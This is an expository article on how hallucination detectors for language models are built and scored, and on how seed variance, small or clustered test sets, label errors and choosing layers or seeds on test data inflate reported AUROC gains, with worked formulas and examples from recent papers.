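# Seed variance, hyperparameter selection and data leakage in the reported gains of detectors for language models

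## How a detector is built, tuned and scored

Large language models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are answers that read well but are false or unsupported by their source material. A hallucination detector scores each output, with higher scores for outputs that are more likely to be hallucinations, so that a user can check or discard the highest-scoring ones. Some detectors use only the text, and others use the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words. Still others use the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Researchers call a small classifier trained on hidden states a probe.

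Researchers who propose a new detector usually test it and older ones on the same data, then report the gain, which is the new detector's AUROC minus an older one's. AUROC measures how well a detector's scores rank hallucinated responses above correct ones. It ranges from 0 to 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A point is 0.01 of AUROC, so a rise from 0.80 to 0.82 is a gain of two points. Papers on detectors commonly report gains of one to five points. Whether a gain of that size means the new detector is better depends on how the researchers obtained the two AUROCs.

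### From questions to hidden states

In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) describe every step in building a detector called LOTUS. They began with four public sets of questions: TruthfulQA (817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception), TriviaQA (9,960), NQ-Open (3,610) and the English part of TyDiQA-GP (440, each with a passage that contains the answer). They collected ten responses to each question from each of two freely downloadable models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-8B, with a limit of 64 tokens per response.

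There are too many responses to label by hand, so a program does it. It compares each response with the reference answers and marks it correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap in wording, averages at least 0.7 over the references, or if its score from BLEURT, a trained model that judges similarity of meaning, exceeds 0.5 for at least one of them. All other responses are labelled hallucinated. A correct answer in unusual words can therefore be mislabelled, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their labels inherit the biases of the two measures. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that puts 16 detectors through one procedure, instead used the language model GPT-4o-mini to sort responses into correct, hallucinated and abstaining, and dropped the abstentions. So two papers that use the same questions can differ in which responses they count as positive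 cases.

The hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct contain 3,584 numbers per token at each of 28 layers, so a 20-token response has about two million. That is far too many to learn from with a few thousand training responses, and the count changes with the length of the response. Sharma and colleagues kept nine layers. For each layer, they summarised every feature over the tokens of the response (its maximum, its 5th and 95th percentiles, and the same percentiles of its change from one layer to the next). They then projected these summaries onto a small number of directions shared by all responses, which left 896 numbers per response. They trained a random forest, a classifier that averages the predictions of many decision trees (200 here), on these numbers and the labels. The detector's score is the forest's estimated probability that a response is hallucinated.

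### Training, validation and test data

A forest of 200 trees can come close to memorising the responses it was trained on, so its performance on them is a poor guide to its performance on new ones. Researchers therefore divide the data into three parts, and each such division is called a split. They fit the classifier on the *training data*. They use the *validation data* to choose settings, which are values fixed before or outside training, such as which layer to use or what type of classifier to fit. They use the *test data* to measure the finished detector, and this measurement is valid only if nothing about the test data has influenced the earlier steps.

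Li and colleagues split their data into training, validation and test sets of 60, 20 and 20 per cent, with the same ratio of hallucinated to correct responses in each. *LUMOS* (2026) uses the validation set in a typical way. It trains a probe for every layer, then chooses the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out development data, another name for validation data.

LOTUS has no validation set. Sharma and colleagues used the same choice of layers, projection sizes and classifier for both models and all four datasets. They split the questions that the model had answered correctly at least once in ten tries, with 75 per cent for training and 25 per cent for testing, and put all the questions it always got wrong in the test set. They also kept all ten responses to a question on the same side of the split, because a detector trained on some responses to a question has an unfair advantage on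 the rest.

Sampling the model's responses and splitting the data are both random, and fitting the classifier usually is too. A neural network starts from random weights and is trained on the examples in random order, while a forest uses random draws to make its trees differ. A number called the seed fixes the outcome of each random step, so that anyone can repeat the run exactly. A different seed gives a different but equally valid run. Sharma and colleagues ran five seeds and, for each seed, gave every detector the same training and test questions. They did not resample the responses between runs, so the spread they report includes variation from the split and the fitting but not from the sampling. Li and colleagues used a single seed, 42, throughout.

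### AUROC by counting pairs

Take every pair that consists of one hallucinated and one correct response. The detector wins the pair if the hallucinated response has the higher score, and a tie counts as half a win. AUROC is the share of pairs won. With $m$ hallucinated responses scored $s_1, \dots, s_m$ and $n$ correct ones scored $t_1, \dots, t_n$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_i = t_j]\right),$$

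where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. This is the same as the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response outscores a randomly chosen correct one, with ties split evenly.

Suppose a test set has three hallucinated responses, with scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three correct ones, with scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine pairs:

| | Correct, 0.6 | Correct, 0.3 | Correct, 0.1 |
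|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hallucinated, 0.6 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Hallucinated, 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The detector gets 7.5 of the nine pairs right, so its AUROC is 0.833. If the lowest hallucinated score had been 0.65 instead of 0.4, the total would be 8.5 and the AUROC 0.944. The 11-point gain from one response is so large only because the example is tiny, but real test sets have the same problem in a milder form. In a real test set, most pairs also compare responses to different questions. A detector can get many of these pairs right by recognising hard questions, without being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

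AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all six scores were divided by ten, it would stay at 0.833, but a user who flags everything above 0.5 would now flag nothing. AUROC therefore doesn't show where to put the threshold, or how many false alarms a given threshold would produce. It also doesn't measure calibration, such as whether nine in ten of the responses that score 0.9 are hallucinated. Researchers accept these limits because they want to compare detectors before anyone has picked a threshold. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a comparison of 22 detectors, gives that as one reason for using AUROC. Another is that AUROC does not depend on the proportion of hallucinated responses, which varied a good deal between the paper's datasets.

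### How much a detector learns from labels

Computing any detector's AUROC requires labels, but only some detectors need labels before that step. This difference is easy to miss in a results table that lists all the detectors together.

Label-free scores need no labelled examples. The simplest is perplexity, which is high when the model assigned low probability, on average, to the tokens it wrote. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses a score that requires sampling several responses to a question. It groups the responses that mean the same and computes $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of responses in group $c$. If ten responses all have the same meaning, the semantic entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is about 0.69.

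Supervised probes learn from labelled examples, as LOTUS does. SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) is a small neural network that estimates whether a statement is true from its hidden state at one layer. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers and tested each probe on a topic they had left out of its training. HARP (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the roughly 256 directions of the hidden state that least affect the model's choice of the next token. It scores every token with a small neural network and takes the highest token score as the score of the response. ACT-ViT, which Sharma and colleagues compared with LOTUS, treats the hidden states of a response as a grid of layers by tokens and trains a network modelled on image classifiers to read that grid.

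*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) trains a detector without labels but appears to need them for tuning. Du, Xiao and Li start from unlabelled responses, find the directions in which their hidden states vary most, guess that responses lying far out along those directions are hallucinated, and train a classifier on the guesses. They chose the layer, the number of directions and the cut-off for the guesses on a separate validation set of 100 question-answer pairs. They do not explicitly say that these pairs are labelled, but it is hard to see how the choice could work otherwise, since without labels there is no way to tell which setting detects hallucinations better.

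Other researchers tend to class HaloScope as a method that needs no labels. Sharma and colleagues list it among their label-free baselines, and *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) lists it among probes with unsupervised training. The training does not use labels, but on TruthfulQA Du and colleagues had only 512 unlabelled responses to train on, so the 100 labelled pairs they used to choose settings are not negligible. Perplexity, in the same table, had no settings to choose and so got no help from labels. With LLaMA-2-7b-chat, HaloScope reached 78.64 per cent on TruthfulQA, against 81.04 for a classifier trained on true labels for the same responses. Du and colleagues read the small difference as a sign that labels add little, but it may also mean that the 100 pairs had already supplied part of what labels can add.

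### What a claimed gain looks like

Papers usually present the evidence for a new detector as a table of AUROCs, with detectors in the rows, datasets in the columns and the best number in each column in bold. These are some of the rows that Sharma and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in per cent. The figure after ± is the standard deviation over the five seeds, which they give only for the supervised detectors.

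| Detector | NQ-Open | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 60.49 | 63.62 | 74.19 | 66.75 |
| HARP | 67.73 ± 2.24 | 77.54 ± 1.51 | 88.75 ± 0.33 | 79.90 ± 2.87 |
| ACT-ViT | 79.11 ± 5.80 | 85.40 ± 1.01 | **92.77 ± 0.28** | 82.82 ± 1.46 |
| LOTUS | **79.29 ± 5.24** | **87.83 ± 0.89** | 91.69 ± 0.10 | **87.86 ± 1.95** |

LOTUS leads in three of the table's four columns, but some of these leads are better supported than others. On TyDiQA-GP it is ahead of ACT-ViT by about five points, with standard deviations below two. On NQ-Open it is ahead by only 0.18 points, while each detector's result varies by more than five points from seed to seed. The NQ-Open lead may still not be pure luck, because both detectors were run on the same five splits and their results may have risen and fallen together, leaving the difference fairly steady. Checking this would require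 the difference on each split, which the table does not report.

Many tables give less detail than this. Hu and colleagues claim an AUROC of 92.8 per cent for HARP on TriviaQA with the same Qwen model, 7.5 points above the best earlier detector, but their results table gives one number per cell with no standard deviations. Sharma and colleagues, who had a competing detector to promote, later ran HARP's released code against the same six earlier detectors, using their own responses and their own split. On NQ-Open, HARP's margin over the best of the six fell from 5.1 points to 1.8. On TriviaQA, it rose from 7.5 points to 13.3, because HARP's AUROC fell by four points and the older detectors' fell further. Too many things changed at once to attribute these shifts to a particular cause, but they show that the size of a gain can depend heavily on choices that have nothing to do with the detector.

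So the question to ask of a claimed gain is how much of it would reappear if someone reran the experiment with new seeds, on data where no information passes from the test set into training or the choice of settings. The same question applies beyond hallucination detection, because researchers also use AUROC to score detectors of machine-written text, of documents in a model's training data, and of deception by a model. AUROC counts pairs in the same way for these detectors, and a small test set or a lucky split can produce a gain in the same ways. Measurements on hallucination probes can't establish how large these effects are in those fields.

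## How much AUROC moves when the test set, the split or the seed changes

Researchers want to know how well a detector ranks a model's responses in general, but they can only measure its AUROC on the responses in their test set. A second test set of the same size, drawn in the same way, would give a different AUROC for the same detector. Redrawing the training data or the sampled responses can move it further. A gain of two points is weak evidence of a better detector if rerunning the experiment typically moves AUROC by three.

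### Error from a finite test set

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in a radiology paper called *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for the typical size of this error, known as the standard error. For an AUROC of $A$ measured on $m$ hallucinated and $n$ correct responses, it is

$$\text{SE}(A)=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(m-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{mn}},$$

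$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

AUROC is an average over $mn$ pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each response appears in many of them. One correct response with an unusually high score puts many pairs in the wrong order. $Q_1$ is the probability that two random hallucinated responses both outscore the same correct one, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one hallucinated response outscores two random correct ones. If pairs that share a response were independent, both would equal $A^2$ and only the first term would remain.

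For an AUROC of 0.80 with 100 responses of each kind, $Q_1$ is 0.667, $Q_2$ is 0.711 and $A^2$ is 0.64. The three terms in the numerator are 0.16, 2.64 and 7.04, which add up to 9.84. Dividing by the 10,000 pairs and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.031, or about three points. If the pairs were independent, it would be 0.4 points. With 1,000 responses of each kind, the standard error is 0.010, or one point, so a test set ten times larger cuts it only about threefold. Reducing it to half a point would take about 3,900 of each.

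With 100 responses of each kind, the 95 per cent confidence interval for an AUROC of 0.80 is about two standard errors either side, or 0.74 to 0.86. That width of 0.12 is larger than most of the gains that papers report. The difference in AUROC between two detectors scored on the same responses usually varies less than either AUROC, and a later section covers how to test it.

The rarer class limits the precision of AUROC, so the total size of a test set can mislead. With 100 hallucinated responses and 10,000 correct ones, the standard error is 0.027, which is less than 0.005 below its value with 100 of each.

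The precision required depends on the question. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a clinical study of patients with acute respiratory distress, used the formula to check its sample size. With an expected AUROC of 0.75 and groups of 41 and 152 patients, the standard error was 0.047 and the interval ran from about 0.66 to 0.84. The investigators considered that narrow enough to judge whether a blood marker is useful, but it would be far too wide to tell whether one marker beats another by two points.

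The expressions for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are approximations that assume the scores follow a particular distribution, but they seem to work well. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares the formula with DeLong's method, which uses the actual scores, on forty datasets from drug discovery. The two methods agreed closely, differing most on the two datasets with the fewest positives (eight and sixteen). The formula also assumes that the responses are independent, which is a bigger problem for hallucination detectors.

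### Resampling questions

The bootstrap estimates the same error without a formula. The researcher keeps the trained detector and its scores fixed and draws a new test set at random from the old one, putting each item back after drawing it, so some items appear several times and others not at all. The researcher computes AUROC on the new set, then repeats the draw and the calculation a thousand times or more. The range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the results is a confidence interval.

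When a dataset has several responses per question, treating them as independent usually makes the standard error of the AUROC too small. As an extreme case, suppose a test set has ten responses to each of 100 questions, all ten responses to a question have the same label and the same score, and the responses to half the questions are hallucinated. The test set then has 1,000 responses but only 100 independent observations. At an AUROC of 0.80, the formula gives a standard error of 0.014 for 500 responses of each kind, but the correct figure is the 0.045 it gives for 50 of each kind. A bootstrap that draws single responses would reproduce the smaller figure, because it treats ten copies as ten separate observations. A question-level bootstrap avoids this mistake by drawing whole questions with all their responses. Real responses to one question are less alike than in this example, so the true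 standard error usually lies between the two figures.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, resamples questions for this reason. The study uses probes to predict whether an answer will be correct, on a model that passes each token through the same layers four times, and it samples four answers per question. Kirin measured how much AUROC rose when hidden states were added to a classifier that already used the answer's length and the model's confidence. On the first 170 logic questions the rise was 14.1 points, with a wide interval from 0.4 to 29.0 because the held-out data had only about 19 incorrect answers. On 510 new questions the rise was 9.5 points, with an interval from 3.8 to 15.7, and on another 599 it was again 9.5. AUROC rose in all three sets, but the first estimate was nearly 50% larger than the later two.

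Medical researchers face the same problem when one patient contributes several lesions. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* used the Hanley–McNeil formula to estimate confidence intervals for studies that reported none, and warns that the formula may understate the uncertainty when several lesions come from the same patient.

### What a new seed changes

The standard error and the bootstrap both take the trained detector as given. A paper that repeats its experiment with new seeds measures something else, and what it measures depends on which random steps the seed controls. This is a typical arrangement:

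| What could change | Does a new seed change it? |
|---|---|
| Test questions | Only if the seed also draws the split |
| Training questions | Only if the seed also draws the split |
| Initial weights, order of training examples, a forest's random draws | Yes |
| Responses sampled from the language model | Rarely, since researchers usually sample once and reuse the responses |
| Labels | No |

"Averaged over five seeds" can mean five different test sets or five refits on the same data, and the refits usually give a much smaller spread in AUROC.

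The best-known measurements of these sources of variation come from other machine learning tasks. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied five: image classification, image segmentation, two language tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source, they ran 200 seeds while holding everything else fixed. Redrawing the data produced the most variance. Changing only the initial weights generally produced less than half as much, and changing only the order of the training examples had about the same effect as changing the weights. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so half the variance means about 70 per cent of the standard deviation.) They also repeated the hyperparameter search 20 times with each of several search methods, which produced about as much variance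 as changing the initial weights.

When Bouthillier and colleagues redrew the data, both the training set and the test set changed. To see which mattered more, they calculated the spread that a finite test set alone would cause in the three classification tasks. This closely matched the spread they observed, so most of the observed spread probably came from which examples landed in the test set.

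This ranking may not carry over to probes, because none of the five tasks involved hidden states or hallucinations. Probes often train on a few hundred questions, so the choice of training questions could matter more. The initial weights could matter less, because a standard logistic regression has a single best solution and reaches it from any starting point.

Sharma and colleagues retrained LOTUS, the random-forest detector from the previous section, on smaller shares of the training questions while keeping the test sets fixed. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-3.1-8B, the average AUROC over five runs was 81.60 per cent with 5 per cent of the training questions and 79.51 per cent with 10 per cent. AUROC rose with larger shares, as expected, so the two-point fall is probably due to which questions happened to be in these two small training sets, which had at most about 30 and 60 questions.

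Refitting LOTUS seems to change AUROC less. The paper reports the same configuration in several tables, and its five-run averages on TruthfulQA with the Qwen model are 87.83, 87.76, 87.50 and 87.49. Sharma and colleagues do not explain the differences. Random steps in the fitting would produce them, but a small code change between experiments could too. The gap between the highest and lowest averages, about a third of a point, is larger than some of the differences the paper reports between LOTUS variants on that dataset, such as 0.04 and 0.11 points.

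The study with the most seeds is from image classification. *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) trained the same small network with 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Accuracy averaged 90.02 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.23. The worst seed reached 89.01 and the best 90.83, a difference of 1.82 percentage points. Most seeds were close to the average, and it took thousands of attempts to find the extremes, so a single run was a fairly good guide if the seed was not chosen for its result. The next section covers what happens when a researcher tries many seeds and keeps the best one. Training for longer did not remove the variation. With 50 seeds for each of three pretrained networks on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, the standard deviation was about 0.1 and the gap between the best and worst seeds was about half a percentage point.

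Picard changed all the random steps of training together, so the study can't separate the effect of the initial weights from that of data order. It also used the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images throughout, so running more seeds could not have measured the error from sampling the test set. At 90 per cent accuracy, the standard error from a test set of that size is 0.30 points, which is larger than the spread over seeds.

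### Sampled responses

A language model may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. New responses change the hidden states, the scores and the labels, yet most studies of detectors, like the one on LOTUS, reuse the same responses in every run.

Darshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, measured part of what this leaves out. They usually sampled three responses per question. When none of the three contained the right answer, they sorted the question by whether most responses gave the same wrong answer or the wrong answers varied. For a smaller set of 150 questions, they sampled eighteen responses per question from a model called LLaDA and compared the results from three responses with those from all eighteen.

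With a single draw of three responses, the share that gave the most common answer differed by about 0.14 on average from its value with eighteen. This is unsurprising, since three responses can only give a share of one third, two thirds or one. But detectors based on agreement between responses depend on quantities of this kind, so a user who samples only three responses gets a noisy score for each question. Three responses and eighteen also sorted about 21 per cent of the hallucinated questions differently.

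These errors largely cancel when averaged over many questions or many draws. Darshan and colleagues were mainly interested in how much higher a detector's AUROC is for varied wrong answers than for repeated ones. With a score based on agreement, this difference on the HotpotQA dataset was 24.4 points with three responses and 25.0 with eighteen.

A stricter test gave less stable results. Darshan and colleagues randomly divided the eighteen responses into two groups of nine, used one group to label and sort the questions and the other to score them, and repeated this fifty times. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA the difference was positive every time. On PopQA, when the score measured how far apart the responses were in meaning, the difference averaged only 1.9 points and was positive in only 76 per cent of the divisions. The questions and the model were the same in all fifty divisions, so whether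 the difference was positive depended only on which responses went into which group.

The evidence is limited to one model, LLaDA, and 50 questions per dataset. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which fills in a whole response over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. Darshan and colleagues did not run a comparable test on ordinary language models or measure how much the AUROC of a hidden-state probe changes with new responses.

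### Labels

Labels are usually fixed across runs, so a mistake in them leaves no trace in the spread. Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the responses labelled hallucinated are really correct, a fraction $\beta$ of those labelled correct are really hallucinated, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores. The measured AUROC is then

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (A-0.5)(1-\alpha-\beta).$$

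If 5 per cent of the labels in each class are wrong, and the errors don't depend on the detectors' scores, a true AUROC of 0.80 comes out as 0.77 however many seeds the researcher runs. The difference in AUROC between two detectors shrinks by a tenth. Errors that depend on the scores can be worse, since they can favour one detector over another.

Sharma and colleagues' labels matched those from the program released with HARP, the competing detector, on 99.27 to 99.94 per cent of responses, depending on the dataset. This is a weak test of whether labels depend on the program used, because the two programs differ only in whether they average a response's wording overlap with the reference answers or take the highest.

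Kirin found a much larger effect from the maximum answer length, a setting that seems unrelated to labelling. On a set of school mathematics problems, 60.6 per cent of answers counted as correct when the model had to stop after 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2 per cent of the answers that the program could read were correct. Many of the "incorrect" answers had reached the token limit before finishing, so a probe trained on the original labels was partly learning to predict which answers would be long.

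### Five seeds of one detector

Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *BEACON*, report the result for each seed, which makes it possible to see what one choice of seed can do. Their detector asks a language model the same question up to 30 times, computes 31 features such as how much the answers differ, and passes them to a classifier made of decision trees. They used 7,617 labelled examples from seven datasets, split into 70 per cent for training, 15 for validation and 15 for testing. Five seeds gave these AUROCs:

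| Seed | AUROC | Difference from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.7940 | −0.0183 |
| 0 | 0.8152 | +0.0029 |
| 1 | 0.8108 | −0.0015 |
| 7 | 0.8171 | +0.0048 |
| 123 | 0.8245 | +0.0122 |

The mean of the five runs is 0.8123, and the squared differences from it add up to 0.000517. Dividing that sum by five and taking the square root gives 0.0102, the standard deviation that Bera and colleagues report. The usual sample estimate divides by one less than the number of runs, here four, and gives 0.0114. With only five runs, the choice of divisor changes the standard deviation by more than a tenth, and researchers often don't report which one they used.

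Bera and colleagues attribute the variation to the random split. The test set had about 1,140 examples, about 61 per cent of them hallucinated. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.013 for such a test set, so redrawing the test set could account for all of the variation.

A paper that had run only seed 42 would have reported 0.794, and one that had run only seed 123 would have reported 0.825. That is a three-point difference with no change to the detector. It doesn't threaten the paper's main comparison, since the best baseline scored 0.5951 and even the worst seed beats it by almost 20 points. (Some of that lead comes from labels. BEACON trained on thousands of labelled examples and this baseline on none.)

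Smaller differences in the same paper are less certain. Bera and colleagues also tested versions of the detector with fewer features, and reported one AUROC for each. The full version scored 0.7885, the ten-feature version 0.7655 and the four-feature version 0.7795. If all the versions used the same split, some of the variation due to the split cancels, but without repeated runs it's hard to say whether the four-feature version really beats the ten-feature one.

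The abstract also presents two kinds of uncertainty as if they were one. It gives the AUROC as 0.8123 ± 0.0102 with a 95 per cent interval from 0.7632 to 0.8251. The interval comes from a bootstrap of the seed 42 run, so it is centred near 0.794. The headline improvement of 22.98 points is from another run, in which a different tree-based classifier scored 0.8249. With the mean AUROC of 0.8123 in place of that score, the improvement is 21.7 points.

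### When a large dataset behaves like a small one

In the previous section's table of results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LOTUS had a standard deviation of 5.24 points on NQ-Open and 0.10 on TriviaQA. Sharma and colleagues attribute the larger figure to the NQ-Open test set, which had only about 280 correct responses.

Qwen answered only 360 of NQ-Open's 3,610 questions correctly at least once in ten tries. The test set included a quarter of those, 90 questions, and all 3,250 that the model always got wrong, so very few of its more than 33,000 responses were correct. TriviaQA had 6,316 questions that the model got right at least once. On NQ-Open with LLaMA-3.1-8B, which answered more of the questions correctly, the standard deviation for LOTUS was only 0.42.

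However, the small number of correct responses explains only part of the spread. For an AUROC of 0.79 with 280 correct responses and 33,000 hallucinated ones, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of about one point, and the observed spread was five times that. The formula treats the 280 responses as independent, but they come from at most 90 questions, and a question the model got right ten times counts ten times as much as one it got right once. The training set, which had only 270 questions, also changed between splits. Sharma and colleagues also tried splitting the data by response instead of by question, which spread a similar number of correct test responses over most of the 360 questions. The standard deviation fell to 1.01 points. Part of that fall came from leakage, because the detector was now tested on questions it had seen in training, and its AUROC rose by 12 points.

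Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. For LOTUS, that means about 3 to 15 points on NQ-Open and about 0.06 to 0.3 points on TriviaQA. These ranges don't overlap, so the standard deviation still appears larger on NQ-Open.

The questions that the model always got wrong were in the test set for every split, so both figures also leave out the variation that would come from drawing a different sample of such questions.

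### Standard deviation and standard error

Papers use the ± sign for both the standard deviation across splits and the standard error of the mean. The standard deviation describes how far a single run typically falls from the average of many runs, while the standard error describes how precisely the runs estimate that average. If the $k$ runs are independent and have standard deviation $s$, the standard error of their mean is $s/\sqrt{k}$.

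For BEACON, the standard deviation is 1.14 points and the standard error of the mean is $1.14/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.51. For LOTUS on NQ-Open, they are 5.24 and 2.34. With five runs, reporting the standard error instead of the standard deviation makes the result look more than twice as stable. More runs shrink the standard error but leave the standard deviation roughly unchanged, because results still vary just as much from one split to another.

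The runs are rarely independent, though, since they reuse the same data. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of the mean when the runs have an average correlation of $\rho$:

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{s^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\, s^2.$$

More runs shrink only the first term. With a standard deviation of one point and a correlation of 0.5, five runs give a standard error of 0.77 points, compared with 0.45 if the runs were independent. With a hundred runs at the same correlation, the standard error is still 0.71.

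The correlation between runs is high when most sources of variation stay fixed. In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues described changing only the initial weights as the predominant practice. On the language task where this worked best, averaging a hundred such runs was only about as accurate as averaging two runs that varied everything, including the hyperparameter search. Varying everything except the search was much more accurate, and on some tasks it came close to a hundred fully independent runs. A hundred runs took 21 hours of computing this way, compared with 1,070 hours when they repeated the search for each run.

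## Picking the best setting on the data that is reported

A finite test set is as likely to understate a detector's AUROC as to overstate it, so the errors tend to average out over many measurements. But when researchers measure several settings on the test set and report the highest result, that result tends to be too high. The setting with the highest score is often a good one whose score was also raised by chance, and the chance gain will not carry over to new data. Selection bias is the amount by which the best score overstates the true AUROC of the setting that achieved it.

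### How large the bias can be

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on each of ten layers, and every probe has a true AUROC of 0.80. With 100 responses of each kind in the test set, each measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.031. If the ten errors were independent, the highest measured AUROC would average about 0.85. A researcher who picked the layer with the highest test score would then report an average gain of about five points, even though that layer is no better than the other nine.

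In practice the errors are not independent, because the researcher scores all ten probes on the same responses. An unusually easy test set raises every score. To separate the shared luck from the rest, write the measured AUROC of setting $i$ as

$$X_i = A + s\left(\sqrt{r}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-r}\,Z_i\right),$$

where $A$ is the true AUROC, $s$ is the standard error, $r$ is the correlation between the errors of any two settings, and the $Z$s are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. $Z_0$ moves all the scores together and averages zero, so it has no effect on which setting wins. The winner is the setting with the highest $Z_i$, which gives

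$$\text{selection bias} = s\,\sqrt{1-r}\;c_k,$$

where $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws. For ten settings $c_k$ is 1.54, so with independent errors the bias is 0.031 × 1.54, or 4.8 points. With a correlation of 0.95, it is 1.1 points.

| Settings tried | $c_k$ | Bias in points, $r = 0$ | Bias in points, $r = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
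| 10 | 1.54 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.0 | 2.2 |

The bias depends less on the number of settings than on how correlated their scores are. Going from ten settings to a hundred raises the bias by about 60 per cent, while going from a correlation of 0.95 to none multiplies it by more than four.

The quantity $s\sqrt{1-r}$ is also the expected standard deviation of the measured scores of equally good settings, so a researcher can estimate it from those scores. The five BEACON seeds in the previous section had a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Multiplying by 1.16 predicts that the best seed will lead the average by 1.3 points, and the actual lead was 1.2. Picard's 10,000 image-classification seeds had a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points of accuracy, which predicts a lead of 0.89 for the best seed, and the actual lead was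 0.81. Reporting only the best seed would have added that lead to the result without any change to the method.

Picking the best seed inflates a result less when the seeds reuse the same test items. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a study of probes for bias in language models, used five seeds to re-split one sample for cross-validation. A significance test that treated the five resulting AUROCs as independent gave false positives in 22 to 37 per cent of cases with no effect, instead of the intended 5 per cent. The five results mostly shared the same errors, so picking the best of them would add little to the reported AUROC.

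The formula gives the worst case, in which all the settings are equally good. If one setting is far better than the rest, it is picked because it is better, and the bias is small. The effect on a reported gain also depends on how many settings were tried for the older detector. If its AUROC is the best of a similar number of settings, the two biases roughly cancel. If only one setting was tried, the reported gain includes the new detector's whole bias.

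### The best layer

In work on probes, the setting most often picked on the evaluation data is the layer. Researchers often train one probe per layer and report the layer with the highest AUROC on that data, sometimes called the oracle layer. A user can't pick a layer this way before deployment, because doing so requires labels for the responses the detector is supposed to judge.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured what this choice is worth. They trained logistic regression probes on three models and three datasets and averaged the AUROCs over the nine combinations:

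| Layer read | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Oracle layer | 0.952 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.934 |
| Random layer | 0.918 |
| Last layer | 0.918 |

Most of the 3.4-point difference between the oracle layer and the last layer is probably real. The smallest dataset had 4,135 responses, which gives a standard error of about 0.4 points at these AUROCs. Even if the errors were independent, the highest measured AUROC among 32 equally good layers would be only about 0.8 points too high. But a paper that reports its own probe at the oracle layer and a competitor's at the last layer could still show a gain of three points that has nothing to do with the design of the probe.

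Lee and colleagues mostly avoided this by also reading SAPLMA, and the probes that first compress the hidden states, at the oracle layer. But in a separate comparison they read semantic entropy probes, which learn to predict semantic entropy from a hidden state, only at the last layer. There they found another setting mattered almost as much. The average AUROC rose from 0.889 to 0.921 when they gave these probes the same strong penalty on large weights that they used for their own method.

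Their own detector, LayerMix, ranks the layers by cross-validation within the training data, trains a probe on each of the top five and averages their predictions. It reached 0.954, which is 0.2 points above the oracle layer, even though selection favoured the oracle. However, five was the best number of layers they tried. Averaging over three or ten layers gave 0.952, the same as the oracle. When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stricter form of cross-validation, the results changed by up to one point. They call this negligible, and it is small compared with LayerMix's lead over the last layer, but it is up to five times the lead over the oracle.

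Picking the best setting on the test data tends to inflate the result more when the test set is small. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, used 400 items per dataset and tested on 80 of them. The paper reports the layer with the highest mean AUROC over three seeds, apparently measured on the test data. With 80 test items, an AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of 3.4 points. Assuming a correlation of 0.95 between the scores of the 33 candidate layers, picking the best one would inflate the AUROC by about 1.6 points if the seeds shared one test set, and by less if each seed drew its own.

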